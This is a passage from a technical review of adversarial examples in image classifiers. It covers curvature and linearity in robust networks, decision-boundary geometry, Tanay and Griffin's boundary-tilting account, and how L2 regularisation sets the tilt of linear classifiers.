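The difference probably comes from the initial weights. Suppose each pixel appears four times. A linear classifier's score on the data then depends only on the sum of each pixel's four weights. The weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and (11, −9, 11, −9) both add up to 4, so they give identical scores on all the data. But an attacker who changes each copy separately by up to ε can shift the score by 4ε with the first set and 40ε with the second. The SVM's L2 penalty favours the first set because its weights are smaller. Plain gradient descent would leave the differences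 between the four weights at their random starting values.

That reasoning is exact only for linear classifiers, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observed results consistent with it in their networks. During training, gradients shrank on the training images and grew on the test images, and the gap widened in proportion to √n. They suggest that the networks tend to revert to their initial gradients away from the training points.

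The regularisation that removed the dependence on image size was adversarial training, which means training on perturbed inputs with their correct labels. The perturbations came from projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes several small gradient steps and after each one brings the perturbation back within the permitted size. As the training perturbations grew, accuracy hardly changed at first, then began to fall at about the point where vulnerability stopped growing with image size. For a given accuracy, a strongly regularised network was no more vulnerable on enlarged images than on the originals.

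The researchers then used images whose extra pixels carry real detail, taking about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in twelve classes, at 256 pixels a side and at smaller sizes. Vulnerability depended on dimension much as before. But adversarial training now gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness at full resolution than at the smaller sizes, so the extra detail helped a regularised network.

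These results are limited to very small attacks. In the resizing experiments, each pixel could change by at most 0.08% of its range, about a fifth of one grey level, and almost any smooth function is close to linear over such a short distance. In a separate experiment on images of the original size, with changes of up to 0.5% of the range, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average size of the loss gradient predicted vulnerability almost perfectly, regardless of how the network was trained. This is good evidence for a first-order effect at small scales, but it doesn't show that networks stay linear over the distances that larger attacks cover.

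### Linear responses, flat boundaries and large gradients

Several groups have found that robust networks are more linear than non-robust ones. The linear explanation predicts the opposite, because it attributes vulnerability to excessive linearity. Interpreting this result requires distinguishing three properties that are easily confused: a score that responds linearly to the input, a flat boundary, and a large gradient.

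The table describes four made-up scores for an image that lies 0.5 from the boundary. In the first three, d is the distance to a flat boundary. In the last, the boundary is a circle of radius 1 and the score falls steadily with distance from its centre.

| Score | Response on the way to the boundary | Boundary | Gradient at the image | Score ÷ gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | linear | flat | 1 | 0.5 |
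| 10d | linear | flat | 10 | 0.5 |
| d³ | curved | flat | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 1 − ‖**x**‖ | linear | curved | 1 | 0.5 |

All four classifiers are equally robust at this image. The one with a gradient of 10 is no easier to fool, because its score is also ten times as high. Dividing the score by the gradient gives the correct distance to the decision boundary only when the response is linear.

Small gradients can also be misleading. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, trained networks well past the point of best test loss and found that the loss gradient often vanished at inputs away from the boundary, with many gradients computed as exactly zero. When the computed gradient is zero, FGSM has no direction to follow, and we can infer little from its failure about how far away the boundary is.

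### Robust networks respond more linearly

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, fine-tuned a trained CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). They measured the curvature of the loss, which is how fast its gradient varies as the image changes, before and after fine-tuning. Because a ReLU network's class scores have no curvature within a single linear piece, they compared gradients a small but finite distance apart. Averaged over 100 test images, the curvature fell sharply. Cross-sections through the input space also showed that the decision boundaries had become flatter and farther from the images.

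They then attacked both networks, allowing changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value. The DeepFool attack repeatedly approximates the boundary as flat and steps towards it.

| Accuracy under attack | FGSM (one step) | DeepFool | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 38.0% | 11.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

The linear explanation applies better to the robust network than to the original, more vulnerable one. A single attack step did almost as much damage to the robust network as twenty steps, but much less to the original network. For a linear classifier with two classes, one step is already the best possible attack. With ten classes, more steps can help because the attack can settle on a particular wrong class, but the original network's gap of 38 percentage points between one step and twenty suggests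 that its scores are considerably nonlinear within 4/255.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also worked out how curvature affects robustness when the loss is roughly quadratic around an image. Let c be the rise in loss that causes an error, g the length of the gradient and ν the greatest curvature. If the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature, a step of length r raises the loss by gr + νr²/2, and the smallest successful step is

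r = (g/ν) (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

With g = 1 and c = 1, the step has length 1 if there is no curvature (the limit as ν goes to zero), 0.5 if ν = 4 and 0.25 if ν = 24. A gradient of 2 without curvature also gives 0.5. Steepness and upward curvature both bring the boundary closer, so either can make a network vulnerable. In general, the formula gives a lower bound on the step length. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature averaged 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after, so the bound is tighter for the robust network.

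Lower curvature might still be a by-product of adversarial training and not the reason it works. A method called CURE tests this by fine-tuning networks on ordinary images with a penalty on curvature alone. It penalises the change in the loss gradient between an image and a point a short way along its FGSM direction. Against 20-step PGD with changes of up to 8/255, CURE raised the robust accuracy of a Wide ResNet (a broad version of a standard deep network) from 0% to 41.4%, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 83.1%. Increasing the attack to 100 steps lowered robust accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that needs no gradients left it at 44.5%, so the penalty had not simply hidden the gradient from attackers.

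Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues present this as the reverse of the "too linear" hypothesis, but that is only partly right, because they measured the loss and Goodfellow and colleagues were talking about scores. Even an exactly linear score gives a curved loss. For example, if a two-class linear classifier with the softplus loss gives an image a score of 5, the loss is 0.007 and nearly flat. If an attacker then shifts the score by −10, extrapolating from the slope at the image gives a loss of 0.07, but the actual loss is 5.0. A test on the loss would therefore count a perfectly linear and badly vulnerable classifier as strongly nonlinear.

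### What a linear loss guarantees

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, defined such a test. Their measure γ is the largest gap, over all permitted perturbations **δ**, between the actual loss and the loss that the gradient predicts:

γ = max |ℓ(**x** + **δ**) − ℓ(**x**) − **δ** · ∇ℓ(**x**)|

They applied it to CIFAR-10 networks during adversarial training, with perturbations of up to 8/255. γ was around 10 when the training attack took only one or two steps, and around 0.1 when it took four or more. Networks trained against weak attacks had learned a contorted loss surface on which a short gradient search fails to find adversarial examples, although a stronger attack could still find them. Researchers call this gradient obfuscation. Added nonlinearity can therefore make a network look robust when the attack is weak, which is a reason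 for caution about the old hope of making networks robust by making them less linear.

Qin and colleagues penalised both γ and the change in loss that the gradient predicts. They report that penalising γ alone can be enough, given standard losses and some reasonable approximations, though adding the gradient term worked better on some data, especially ImageNet. Nonlinearity and steepness are linked because the usual classification loss cannot fall below zero. Suppose the loss at an image is 0.1 and follows a straight line to within γ = 0.05. A step against the gradient can then lower the predicted loss by at most 0.15, because a larger drop would make the actual loss negative. By symmetry, a step along the gradient can raise the predicted loss by at most 0.15. The attacked loss is therefore at most 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.3, which leaves the correct class with a probability of at least 74%.

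If a loss is low and nearly linear all around an image, its slope there must be small. This explains much of the apparent conflict with Goodfellow and colleagues, whose argument requires a slope large enough to cancel the score. It also means that the success of a penalty on the loss's curvature doesn't show that curvature alone is the cause, since the penalty may also reduce the slope.

Qin and colleagues compared the methods on one architecture under a common set of attacks, again with changes of up to 8/255:

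| Training method | Clean accuracy | Weak attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 57.94% | 49.79% |
| Curvature penalty (CURE) | 84.45% | 49.41% | 45.51% |
| Local linearity penalty | 86.28% | 56.44% | 52.81% |

CURE kept most of its robustness under the stronger attack, although it was the least robust of the three. On ImageNet, the local linearity penalty reached 47% robust accuracy at 4/255, and training with it was five times faster than adversarial training.

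Later researchers have treated low curvature as a goal. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) uses a similar penalty to prevent catastrophic overfitting, a failure of adversarial training that uses attacks requiring little compute. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activation functions with less curvature largely prevent robust overfitting, which ordinary regularisation had failed to do. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) computes an upper limit on a network's curvature from the curvature of its layers, and proposes penalising that limit during training to make the network robust.

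### Fifty directions to the boundary

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the boundary itself, which avoids the confusion between score and loss. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and two network architectures, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. For each image they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the network's classification. They then repeated the search, requiring each new perturbation to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, until they had 50. Every perturbed image had to stay within the valid range of pixel values.

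The search found 50 directions for all 100 images, and the later perturbations were not much longer than the first. Moving an image by an L2 distance of 0.25 along the first direction cut the standard network's accuracy from 95.25% to 1.9%. The same distance along the tenth direction cut it to 10.5%. If spread evenly, a distance of 0.25 changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by about one grey level. At a distance of 0.5, the standard network's accuracy fell to zero along each of the first ten directions, while the adversarially trained network kept 65.4% along the first and 87.2% along the tenth. For the standard network, even the fiftieth perturbation was too faint to notice.

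The boundary might be close along each of 50 directions but far away between them, so Paiton and colleagues also tried 100 random mixtures of the directions for each image. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly as they added dimensions, though it was occasionally much greater between the directions than along them. They counted only boundary points within the legal pixel range, which for the standard network meant at least 40% of the mixtures. They conclude that the boundary stays close to an image throughout large, continuous subspaces. This is strong evidence against isolated pockets, although they stopped at 50 dimensions and did not measure the limit.

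The result also replaces some weaker evidence. Tramèr and colleagues counted perpendicular adversarial directions on MNIST, but their method forces pixels back into the legal range after constructing the directions, which changes the angles between them. Paiton and colleagues checked 100 digits and found no pair of directions that was still exactly perpendicular. Using their own method, they found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of MNIST digits, partly because the decision boundary for these digits often lies outside the legal pixel range. Broad adversarial regions are therefore better established for small photographs than for digits.

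Goodfellow and colleagues predicted broad regions, and Paiton and colleagues count their results in favour of that prediction. The regions are as broad as the linear explanation requires, but its simplest geometry, a flat boundary, couldn't produce them. With two classes and a flat boundary, every direction at right angles to the shortest perturbation runs parallel to the boundary, so the search would end after one direction. A linear classifier with ten classes has only nine independent differences between its scores, so the search would end after nine directions, unless the pixel limits deflected it. Finding 50 directions means that the boundary bends around the image or approaches it from many sides.

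Paiton and colleagues also measured curvature at boundary points around 50 of the images. They used networks with smooth activation functions, because ReLU networks have corners where curvature is undefined. Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter, both near adversarial examples and between pairs of test images. The type of training affected curvature much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. The boundaries curved more within the subspaces the search had found than within random ones, and the type of training also made a bigger difference there.

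Robust networks have flatter decision boundaries, which is evidence against the idea that flatness itself causes adversarial examples. But a steep, nearly linear response over very short distances may still cause much of the vulnerability, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found.

The distances fit Tanay and Griffin's account, in which the boundary lies close to the data, but they don't alone favour it over others, because any network that small perturbations can fool has a nearby boundary. Tanay and Griffin claim more specifically that overfitting tilts the boundary along directions in which the data hardly vary. Paiton and colleagues didn't compare their 50 directions with the variance of the data, and they left the relation between adversarial directions, curvature and overfitting to future work.

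## How a tilted boundary comes to lie close to the data

Tanay and Griffin picture images as lying on a thin submanifold of the input space, which an accurate classifier has to cut between the classes. The decision boundary also extends beyond the submanifold, where there is no data, and the angle at which it leaves has very little effect on accuracy. If that angle is shallow, the boundary runs close to the data, and a short step off the submanifold takes almost any image across the boundary.

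Suppose the data are dots on a flat sheet of paper, red on the left and blue on the right, and the boundary is a second sheet that cuts through the first along the line between the colours. If the second sheet stands upright, a dot 10 cm from the line is also 10 cm from that sheet. If it tilts until it makes a 5° angle with the paper, it still separates the colours, but the shortest path from the same dot to the second sheet now leads off the paper and is less than 1 cm long.

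A tilted boundary is another way to resolve the adversarial examples paradox. The classes can be well separated within the submanifold even though every image is close to the boundary. A flat boundary is enough for this, so linear classifiers can have adversarial examples too, whereas the "pockets" guess relied on networks being highly nonlinear. Not all linear classifiers will have them, because the boundary also has to be tilted.

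### Why random noise seldom crosses the boundary

The sheets of paper are a misleading picture of random nudges. In three dimensions, a random nudge would often push a dot through a sheet less than 1 cm away, but in an image space of d dimensions it rarely would, because typically only about 1/√d of the nudge's length is perpendicular to a flat boundary.

One of the classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues attacked was a linear softmax model trained on MNIST with weak weight decay. Adversarial perturbations with a root-mean-square size of 0.062 per pixel, or 1.7 in L2 length, made it misclassify every training image. Gaussian noise of 0.1 per pixel is longer, at 2.8, yet the model misclassified only 5.0% of the noisy images, compared with 6.7% of the unaltered training images. Typically only 0.1 of that 2.8 moves an image directly towards or away from a flat boundary, so the noise would have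 to fluctuate by 17 standard deviations to change the label of an image 1.7 away. With noise of 0.3 per pixel, the error rose to 15.6%, presumably because some images lie much closer to the boundary than average.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* shows that, for a linear classifier with d-dimensional inputs, random noise can on average be at least 0.31√d times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation before it has more than a 1% chance of changing a label. That is about 9 times as long for an MNIST digit and 15 times for an image of 2,500 pixels. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi (2018) proved that the √d rate also holds for Gaussian noise when the classifier's weight vector is random.

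### Projected and mirror images

Researchers often measure how impressive adversarial examples are by finding the step length that makes a classifier wrong on, say, 99% of images. Tanay and Griffin point out that this measure is meaningful only for small steps. As the step grows, the images become visibly distorted or start to look like the other class, and the measure doesn't specify when they stop counting as adversarial.

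They therefore define two reference points for each image. Let **ŵ** be the weight vector scaled to length 1 and d(**x**) the signed distance from the image to the boundary. Then

projected image: p(**x**) = **x** − d(**x**) **ŵ**

mirror image: m(**x**) = **x** − 2d(**x**) **ŵ**

The projected image is the point on the boundary nearest to the original image. The mirror image is equally far from the boundary on the other side, so the classifier gives it the opposite label with the same confidence. The two-pixel image (0.8, 0.6) used earlier lies 0.56 from its classifier's boundary, and its projected image is (0.46, 0.15). Its mirror image is (0.13, −0.30), whose second pixel has a negative brightness. The definition ignores the limits on pixel values, so a screen cannot display every mirror image.

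Now let I and J be the two classes. Tanay and Griffin reason that if a classifier has no adversarial examples, the projected image of any member of I should lie exactly between the classes. The projected image is the midpoint between the original and its mirror image, so the mirror image should be a genuine member of J. The same should hold in the other direction. Their condition for a linear classifier to have no adversarial examples is therefore

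m(I) = J and m(J) = I

In other words, each class must be the mirror of the other.

The half-noise problem meets this condition, because reflecting an image with a black half across the SVM's boundary turns that half white and leaves the noise unchanged.

### From two distances to one angle

Few real classes mirror each other, so Tanay and Griffin also define a graded measure. Let **i** and **j** be the mean images of the two classes. Adversarial examples are strongest when **i** almost coincides with its own mirror image, because a tiny step then takes a typical image to an equally confident wrong answer. They are weakest when the mirror image of **i** coincides with **j**, because crossing the boundary then turns one class average into the other. Adversarial strength combines the two distances:

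strength = arctan( ‖**j** − m(**i**)‖ / ‖**i** − m(**i**)‖ )

The arctangent keeps the result between 0° and 90°. Only the nearest centroid classifier has a strength of zero. Its boundary runs midway between the class means, at right angles to the line joining them. If any boundary meets the mirror condition, it must be this one, because classes that mirror each other have means that mirror each other. But this boundary doesn't always meet the condition, because the means can mirror each other when the individual images don't.

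The strength can be expressed as an angle. Suppose the boundary passes through the midpoint between the means, which we take as the origin. Let h be half the distance between the means and **z** the unit vector pointing from **i** to **j**, so that **i** = −h**z** and **j** = h**z**. The nearest centroid classifier's weight vector points along **z**, so the deviation angle is the angle δ between **ŵ** and **z**.

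- The signed distance from **i** to the boundary is −h cos δ, so **i** and its mirror image are 2h cos δ apart.
- The boundary contains the origin, so reflecting a point through it leaves the point's distance from the origin unchanged. The points **i**, **j** and m(**i**) therefore lie on a sphere of radius h, with **i** and **j** at opposite ends of a diameter.
- The triangle that the three points form has a right angle at m(**i**). By Pythagoras, the distance from m(**i**) to **j** is √(4h² − 4h² cos² δ) = 2h sin δ.

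The ratio of the two distances is tan δ, so its arctangent is δ. By symmetry, the strength is the same for the other class. If the boundary passes much closer to one mean than to the other, the closer class can have strong adversarial examples on its own.

This construction fits in the plane that contains **ŵ** and **z**, however many pixels the images have. Tanay (2018), in *Adversarial Examples, Explained*, calls this plane the tilting plane and compares a simple two-dimensional problem, where a tilted boundary lies close to the data, with a 785-dimensional version, where another boundary bisects similar classes perfectly.

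Tanay and Griffin reached the same angle by another route in 2018. The adversarial distance is the average of y·d(**x**) over the training set, where y is −1 for class I and 1 for class J, so a misclassified image counts as negative. If both classes have the same number of images, the bias adds as much to one class's distances as it takes from the other's, and it cancels. That leaves the difference between the two means, projected onto the weight vector:

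adversarial distance = ½ **ŵ** · (**j** − **i**) = ½ ‖**j** − **i**‖ cos δ

For two classes whose means are 2 apart, the distances are as follows:

| Deviation angle | From a mean to its mirror image | From the mirror image to the other mean | Adversarial distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 45° | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 81° | 0.31 | 1.98 | 0.16 |
| 89° | 0.03 | 2.00 | 0.02 |

As the boundary tilts from 81° to 89°, the adversarial strength rises by only a tenth, but the boundary's distance from the data shrinks by a factor of nine. Distance is therefore the more informative measure for strongly tilted boundaries.

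*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* had already proved an upper limit, consistent with this formula, on the average distance to the boundary. For balanced classes and a linear classifier without a bias, the limit is half the distance between the means plus a term proportional to the error rate. The error term appears because the theorem averages unsigned distances, so misclassified points add to the total instead of reducing it. For a perfectly accurate classifier, this term is zero and the limit equals the value of the cosine formula at a deviation angle of zero.

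If a linear classifier is accurate and its boundary is close to the data, each class must vary little along the direction of its weight vector, **ŵ**. When the images of a class have a standard deviation of σ along **ŵ**, the class mean has to be more than about σ from the boundary, or a good part of the class will fall on the wrong side. For a normally distributed class with 2% error, the mean is 2.05σ from the boundary, so a mean only 0.1 away requires σ to be about 0.05 or less.

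### Tilting the boundary without changing the labels

Low-variance directions also allow the boundary to tilt. Let **u** be a direction along which the data do not vary at all, such as the brightness of a corner pixel that is black in every image. Tilting the boundary means rotating the weight vector towards **u**, while adjusting the bias so that the boundary still cuts the data in the same place. Let α be the weight vector's inclination, which is 0° when it is at right angles to **u** and 90° when it points along **u**. The signed distance from an image to the boundary is then

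d = p cos α + q sin α

where q is the image's position along **u**, measured from the data's average, and p is its position along the part of the weight vector at right angles to **u**, measured from the place where the boundary cuts the data.

If the images have no variance along **u**, q is zero for every image and d = p cos α. Tilting from α₁ to α₂ multiplies every distance by cos α₂ / cos α₁. This factor is positive as long as both angles are below 90°, so every image keeps its label. But the factor shrinks towards zero as α₂ approaches 90°, so we can bring the boundary as close to the images as we like.

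In *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018) tilted a real classifier by hand. They trained logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s, then used principal component analysis to find the direction in which the images vary least, which they expected to lie among border pixels that no digit reaches. They added k times this direction to the weight vector, for five values of k from 0 to 100. All five classifiers had a test error of 2.0%, but as k increased, smaller perturbations were enough to make an image confidently classified as a 3 be classified as a 7 with equal confidence.

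Adding k**u** to the weight vector **w** changes an image's score by k(**u** · **x**), which is zero for every image with no component along **u**. But it also makes the weight vector longer, and an image's distance to the boundary is its score divided by that length. If **w** has length 1 and is at right angles to **u**, setting k to 100 brings every such image about a hundred times closer to the boundary.

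MNIST has many directions a boundary can tilt towards. In their analysis of 3s and 7s, Tanay and Griffin treat about 145 of the 784 directions as having no variance, and many others have very little. Tilting towards a direction with some variance changes some labels, and they calculated how many for normally distributed data centred on the boundary.

If p and q had equal variances, the data would form a round cloud in the plane of p and q. Rotating a line through its centre by 18° would sweep across two opposite wedges, which together contain 18/180, or a tenth, of the points. When the variance along **u** is smaller, we can first stretch the cloud along **u** until it is round. The stretch changes an inclination of α into one whose tangent is r tan α, where r is the standard deviation of q divided by that of p. The share of labels that change is therefore

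(1/π) [ arctan(r tan α₂) − arctan(r tan α₁) ]

with the angles in radians.

In Tanay and Griffin's example, the variance of q is a millionth of the variance of p, so r = 0.001, and the inclination goes from 9° to 81°. The tangents of these angles are 0.158 and 6.31. Multiplying them by r gives 0.00016 and 0.00631, which are so small that their arctangents are nearly equal to them. The share of images whose label changes in this 72° rotation is therefore (0.00631 − 0.00016)/π, or 0.2%.

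The effect on robustness is much larger. If **u** is perpendicular to the line between the class means, the deviation angle δ satisfies cos δ = cos α cos φ, where φ is the angle between **z** and the component of the weight vector perpendicular to **u**. The tilt doesn't affect φ, so the adversarial distance is proportional to cos α. It falls by a factor of 6.3 as α increases from 9° to 81°.

The same formula shows how much the cost of tilting depends on the variance:

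| Variance of q ÷ variance of p | Labels changed, 9° to 81° | Labels changed, 9° to 89° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 44% |
| 1/100 | 17% | 44% |
| 1/10,000 | 2.0% | 17% |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| *Reduction in adversarial distance* | *6.3-fold* | *57-fold* |

Tanay and Griffin conclude that if the data have directions of low variance, then for any boundary there is a tilted one that performs the same or almost the same and has adversarial examples of arbitrary strength. Judging by the table, a boundary can be tilted without limit and still change few labels only if the direction of tilt has no variance at all. Even with a variance ratio of one to a million, tilting to 89.9° would change 17% of the labels.

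However, the formula probably overstates how many labels change when there is a gap between the classes, because it assumes that the data are densest at the boundary, where labels change most easily. Suppose instead that every image has p = 1 or p = −1, and that q has a standard deviation of 0.001. At 81°, an image changes label only if q is larger than 0.158 in magnitude. That is 158 standard deviations, so in practice no labels change. Some label changes may also correct old mistakes rather than add new ones.

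### What the angle leaves out

A deviation angle of zero does not guarantee robustness. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* describes a task in which each image shows a vertical or a horizontal line. In the version with 5 by 5 pixels, the line has brightness 1 and the background 0, except that every pixel is 0.02 brighter in the vertical class and 0.02 darker in the horizontal class. The two class means differ only in overall brightness, so the nearest centroid classifier uses only the sum of the pixels, not the direction of the line. It is perfectly accurate, but darkening every pixel of a vertical-line image by slightly more than 0.02 fools it, even though a person would still see a vertical line.

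No accurate linear classifier does better on this task. For images of 2 by 2 pixels, the best one has an average distance to the boundary of 0.1, while a quadratic classifier that responds to the direction of the line reaches 0.71. The vulnerability comes from the limited flexibility of linear classifiers, not from tilting. Tanay and Griffin accept that the nearest centroid classifier can have adversarial examples and treat them as the unavoidable minimum for a linear classifier. Adversarial strength therefore measures how far a boundary departs from that of the nearest centroid classifier, not how robust that classifier is.

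The closeness of the class means may matter for real digits too. The same researchers trained a linear SVM to tell 4s from 5s, after scaling every image to length 1. On average, a digit was 0.72 from the nearest digit of the other class, but only about a tenth of that from the SVM's boundary. They attribute the boundary's closeness to the small distance between the means. But half that distance is only an upper limit on the average distance to the boundary (apart from the error term), so tilting could have brought the boundary closer still.

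The mirror condition is also very strict. To satisfy it, the mirror image of every handwritten 3 would have to be a proper 7, and every 7 would have to be the mirror image of some 3. Under this condition, a mirror image counts as adversarial even if it is a smudge that a person couldn't name.

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, use a definition closer to the ordinary meaning. They assume that a true linear rule determines the labels, and count a perturbation as a "consistent" attack only if it changes the classifier's answer while leaving the true rule's score unchanged. The perturbation must then run parallel to the true boundary. If β is the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the true one, the shortest consistent attack on an image has an L2 length of

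|d(**x**)| / sin β

A perfectly aligned classifier has no consistent attacks. At β = 9°, a consistent attack has to be 6.4 times as long as the distance to the boundary, and at 81° it has to be only about 1% longer than that distance.

For normally distributed data and a boundary through their centre, Vilucchio and colleagues derive the share of inputs that are open to a consistent attack of length ε:

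2Φ(ε sin β / σ) − 1

Here σ is the standard deviation of the data along the classifier's weight vector, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. To apply this to Tanay and Griffin's example, we assume that the true labels depend only on p, which has a variance of 1. With ε = 0.1, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° raises the vulnerable share from 1.3% to 47%. So tilting greatly increases vulnerability even under a definition that doesn't use mirror images or class means.

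In the formula, the vulnerable share also depends on the dimension d. If the total variance of the data stays the same but is spread evenly over more directions, σ shrinks as 1/√d. For any fixed misalignment, the vulnerable share then approaches 100% as d grows. This is consistent with the view that adversarial examples arise when the boundary lies close to the data, but here high dimension brings it close.

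Both of Tanay and Griffin's measures describe averages, so they can miss vulnerable images. For example, if a normally distributed class has its mean 2.5 from the boundary and a standard deviation of 1 along **ŵ**, about one image in sixty is correctly classified but within 0.5 of the boundary. As Tanay and Griffin note, the adversarial distance also does not depend on the bias. If two classes have means 2 apart, the deviation angle is zero, and the boundary starts midway between the means, shifting it by 3 without rotating it leaves one mean 4 away on the correct side and the other 2 away on the wrong side. The adversarial distance is still 1, although the classifier now gets most of one class wrong.

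The deviation angle also depends on the units of the input. Suppose the class means are (1, 0.001) and (−1, −0.001), and preprocessing multiplies the second coordinate by 1,000. The means become (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the nearest centroid classifier for the rescaled data has weights (1, 1). This classifier is untilted in the rescaled units, but in the original coordinates its weights are (1, 1,000) and its deviation angle is 89.9°, close to the maximum of 90°.

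PCA whitening, a standard preprocessing method that rescales every principal component to the same variance, has this effect on digits. When Tanay and Griffin trained an SVM on whitened 3s and 7s, its test error was only 1.5%, but its deviation angle in pixel space was 90° to the precision they report. Pixel space is the natural space to measure in if an attacker changes pixels, but distances there do not match how different two images look to a person, as Tanay and colleagues acknowledge for both the L2 and L-infinity norms.

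As an explanation, the tilting theorem has the same weakness as the classifier based on rational numbers. It shows that an accurate, strongly tilted boundary exists, but not that training will produce it. Tanay and Griffin's SVMs never tilted towards the flat directions of MNIST, where tilting would not reduce accuracy, because a direction in which the images do not vary cannot help to fit them. With too little regularisation, the SVMs tilted towards directions with little variance, which a classifier can use to fit the last few difficult training images.

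## How regularisation sets the tilt of a linear classifier

Tanay and Griffin (2018) attribute the tilt of weakly regularised classifiers to the length of the weight vector, which determines how many training images influence the boundary.

### Long and short weight vectors

An image's score is its signed distance to the boundary multiplied by the length of the weight vector. The average hinge loss over the training set is therefore

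R = average of max(1 − ‖**w**‖ · y·d(**x**), 0)

Lengthening **w** and scaling the bias to match leaves the boundary where it was, but it changes how much each image adds to the loss:

| Length of **w** | Image 0.5 away, correct side | Image 0.05 away, correct side | Image 0.05 away, wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.995 | 1.005 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 51 |

To get the limit for a long weight vector, take the length outside the maximum. Each image then contributes ‖**w**‖ · max(1/‖**w**‖ − y·d(**x**), 0). As ‖**w**‖ grows, 1/‖**w**‖ goes to zero, so correctly classified images drop out and each misclassified image contributes ‖**w**‖ times its distance from the boundary. The loss becomes

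R ≈ ‖**w**‖ × error distance

where the error distance is the sum of the misclassified images' distances to the boundary, divided by the total number of training images. Minimising it resembles minimising the training error, though the two can differ. If every image lay exactly on the boundary, the error distance would be zero.

A short weight vector has the opposite effect. Once ‖**w**‖ is smaller than 1 divided by the largest distance from any training image to the boundary, the expression 1 − ‖**w**‖ · y·d(**x**) is positive for every image. The maximum then never cuts anything off, and the average is exactly

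R = 1 − ‖**w**‖ × adversarial distance

Minimising this loss maximises the adversarial distance, which is greatest when the deviation angle is zero. The softplus loss used in logistic regression has the same two limits, except that for short weight vectors it is approximately ln 2 − ½‖**w**‖ × adversarial distance.

The L2 penalty λ‖**w**‖² controls the length. A large λ keeps the weight vector short, so all the images count, and a small λ lets it grow until only the images on or near the wrong side matter. Hastie, Rosset and colleagues, in *The Entire Regularization Path for the Support Vector Machine*, give an exact formula for the SVM's weights at every λ:

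**w** = (1/λ) Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ**x**ᵢ

Each αᵢ is 1 if image i lies inside the margin or on the wrong side, 0 if it lies safely outside, and between 0 and 1 if it sits exactly on the margin. When λ is very large, the margin is so wide that every αᵢ is 1. If the classes are also the same size, the sum is proportional to the difference between the class means, so the SVM has the same orientation as the nearest centroid classifier. As λ falls, the margin narrows and more images lie outside it, so fewer contribute to the sum. If the classes are separable, the SVM eventually reaches the maximum-margin boundary, which depends only on the images nearest to it.

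Very strong regularisation can put every image inside the margin. If the classes are also the same size, shifting the boundary without rotating it doesn't change the loss, so training barely constrains the bias. Tanay and Griffin give this as the reason their most heavily regularised SVMs made many errors, for example on 1s versus 8s.

### One bad image

Tanay and Griffin illustrate the effect with a two-dimensional problem in which a single noisy training point makes the boundary tilt. In a numerical version, 50 points of class I lie at (−1, 0) and 49 points of class J lie at (1, 0). The hundredth point belongs to J but lies at (−1, 0.1), next to the points of I.

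An SVM with a modest penalty has weights (1, c) and no bias. The first weight separates the 99 ordinary points, and the second can only help with the bad one. The second weight lowers the bad point's loss by 0.1c, and so the average loss by 0.001c, but it adds λc² to the penalty. The best value of c is 0.0005/λ, up to a maximum of 20, where the bad point reaches the margin and its loss is zero.

| λ | Weights | Deviation angle | Bad point | Adversarial distance |
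|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | (1, 0.1) | 6° | wrong | 0.98 |
| 0.0005 | (1, 1) | 45° | wrong | 0.69 |
| 0.00005 | (1, 10) | 84° | on the boundary | 0.10 |
| 0.000025 or less | (1, 20) | 87° | correct | 0.05 |

Classifying the last point correctly reduces the training error from 1% to zero and brings the boundary about twenty times closer to the data. The boundary has to tilt this far because the bad point differs from class I only along a direction in which the data hardly vary. If the bad point were at (−1, 3) instead, a second weight of 0.67 would be enough, and the weight vector would be only about 34° from the first axis.

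### What the penalty protects against

Tanay and Griffin cite a theorem in support of the link between regularisation and robustness. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, consider an adversary who moves the training points before the SVM sees them. Point i moves by **δ**ᵢ, and the lengths of all the moves together may add up to at most c. If no hyperplane separates the training data, the worst total hinge loss that the adversary can cause is

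c‖**w**‖ + Σᵢ max(1 − yᵢ(**w** · **x**ᵢ + b), 0)

This is the ordinary hinge loss plus a penalty on the length of the weight vector, so a regularised SVM is the solution to a robust optimisation problem. Penalising the length is equivalent to penalising its square once the constant is adjusted.

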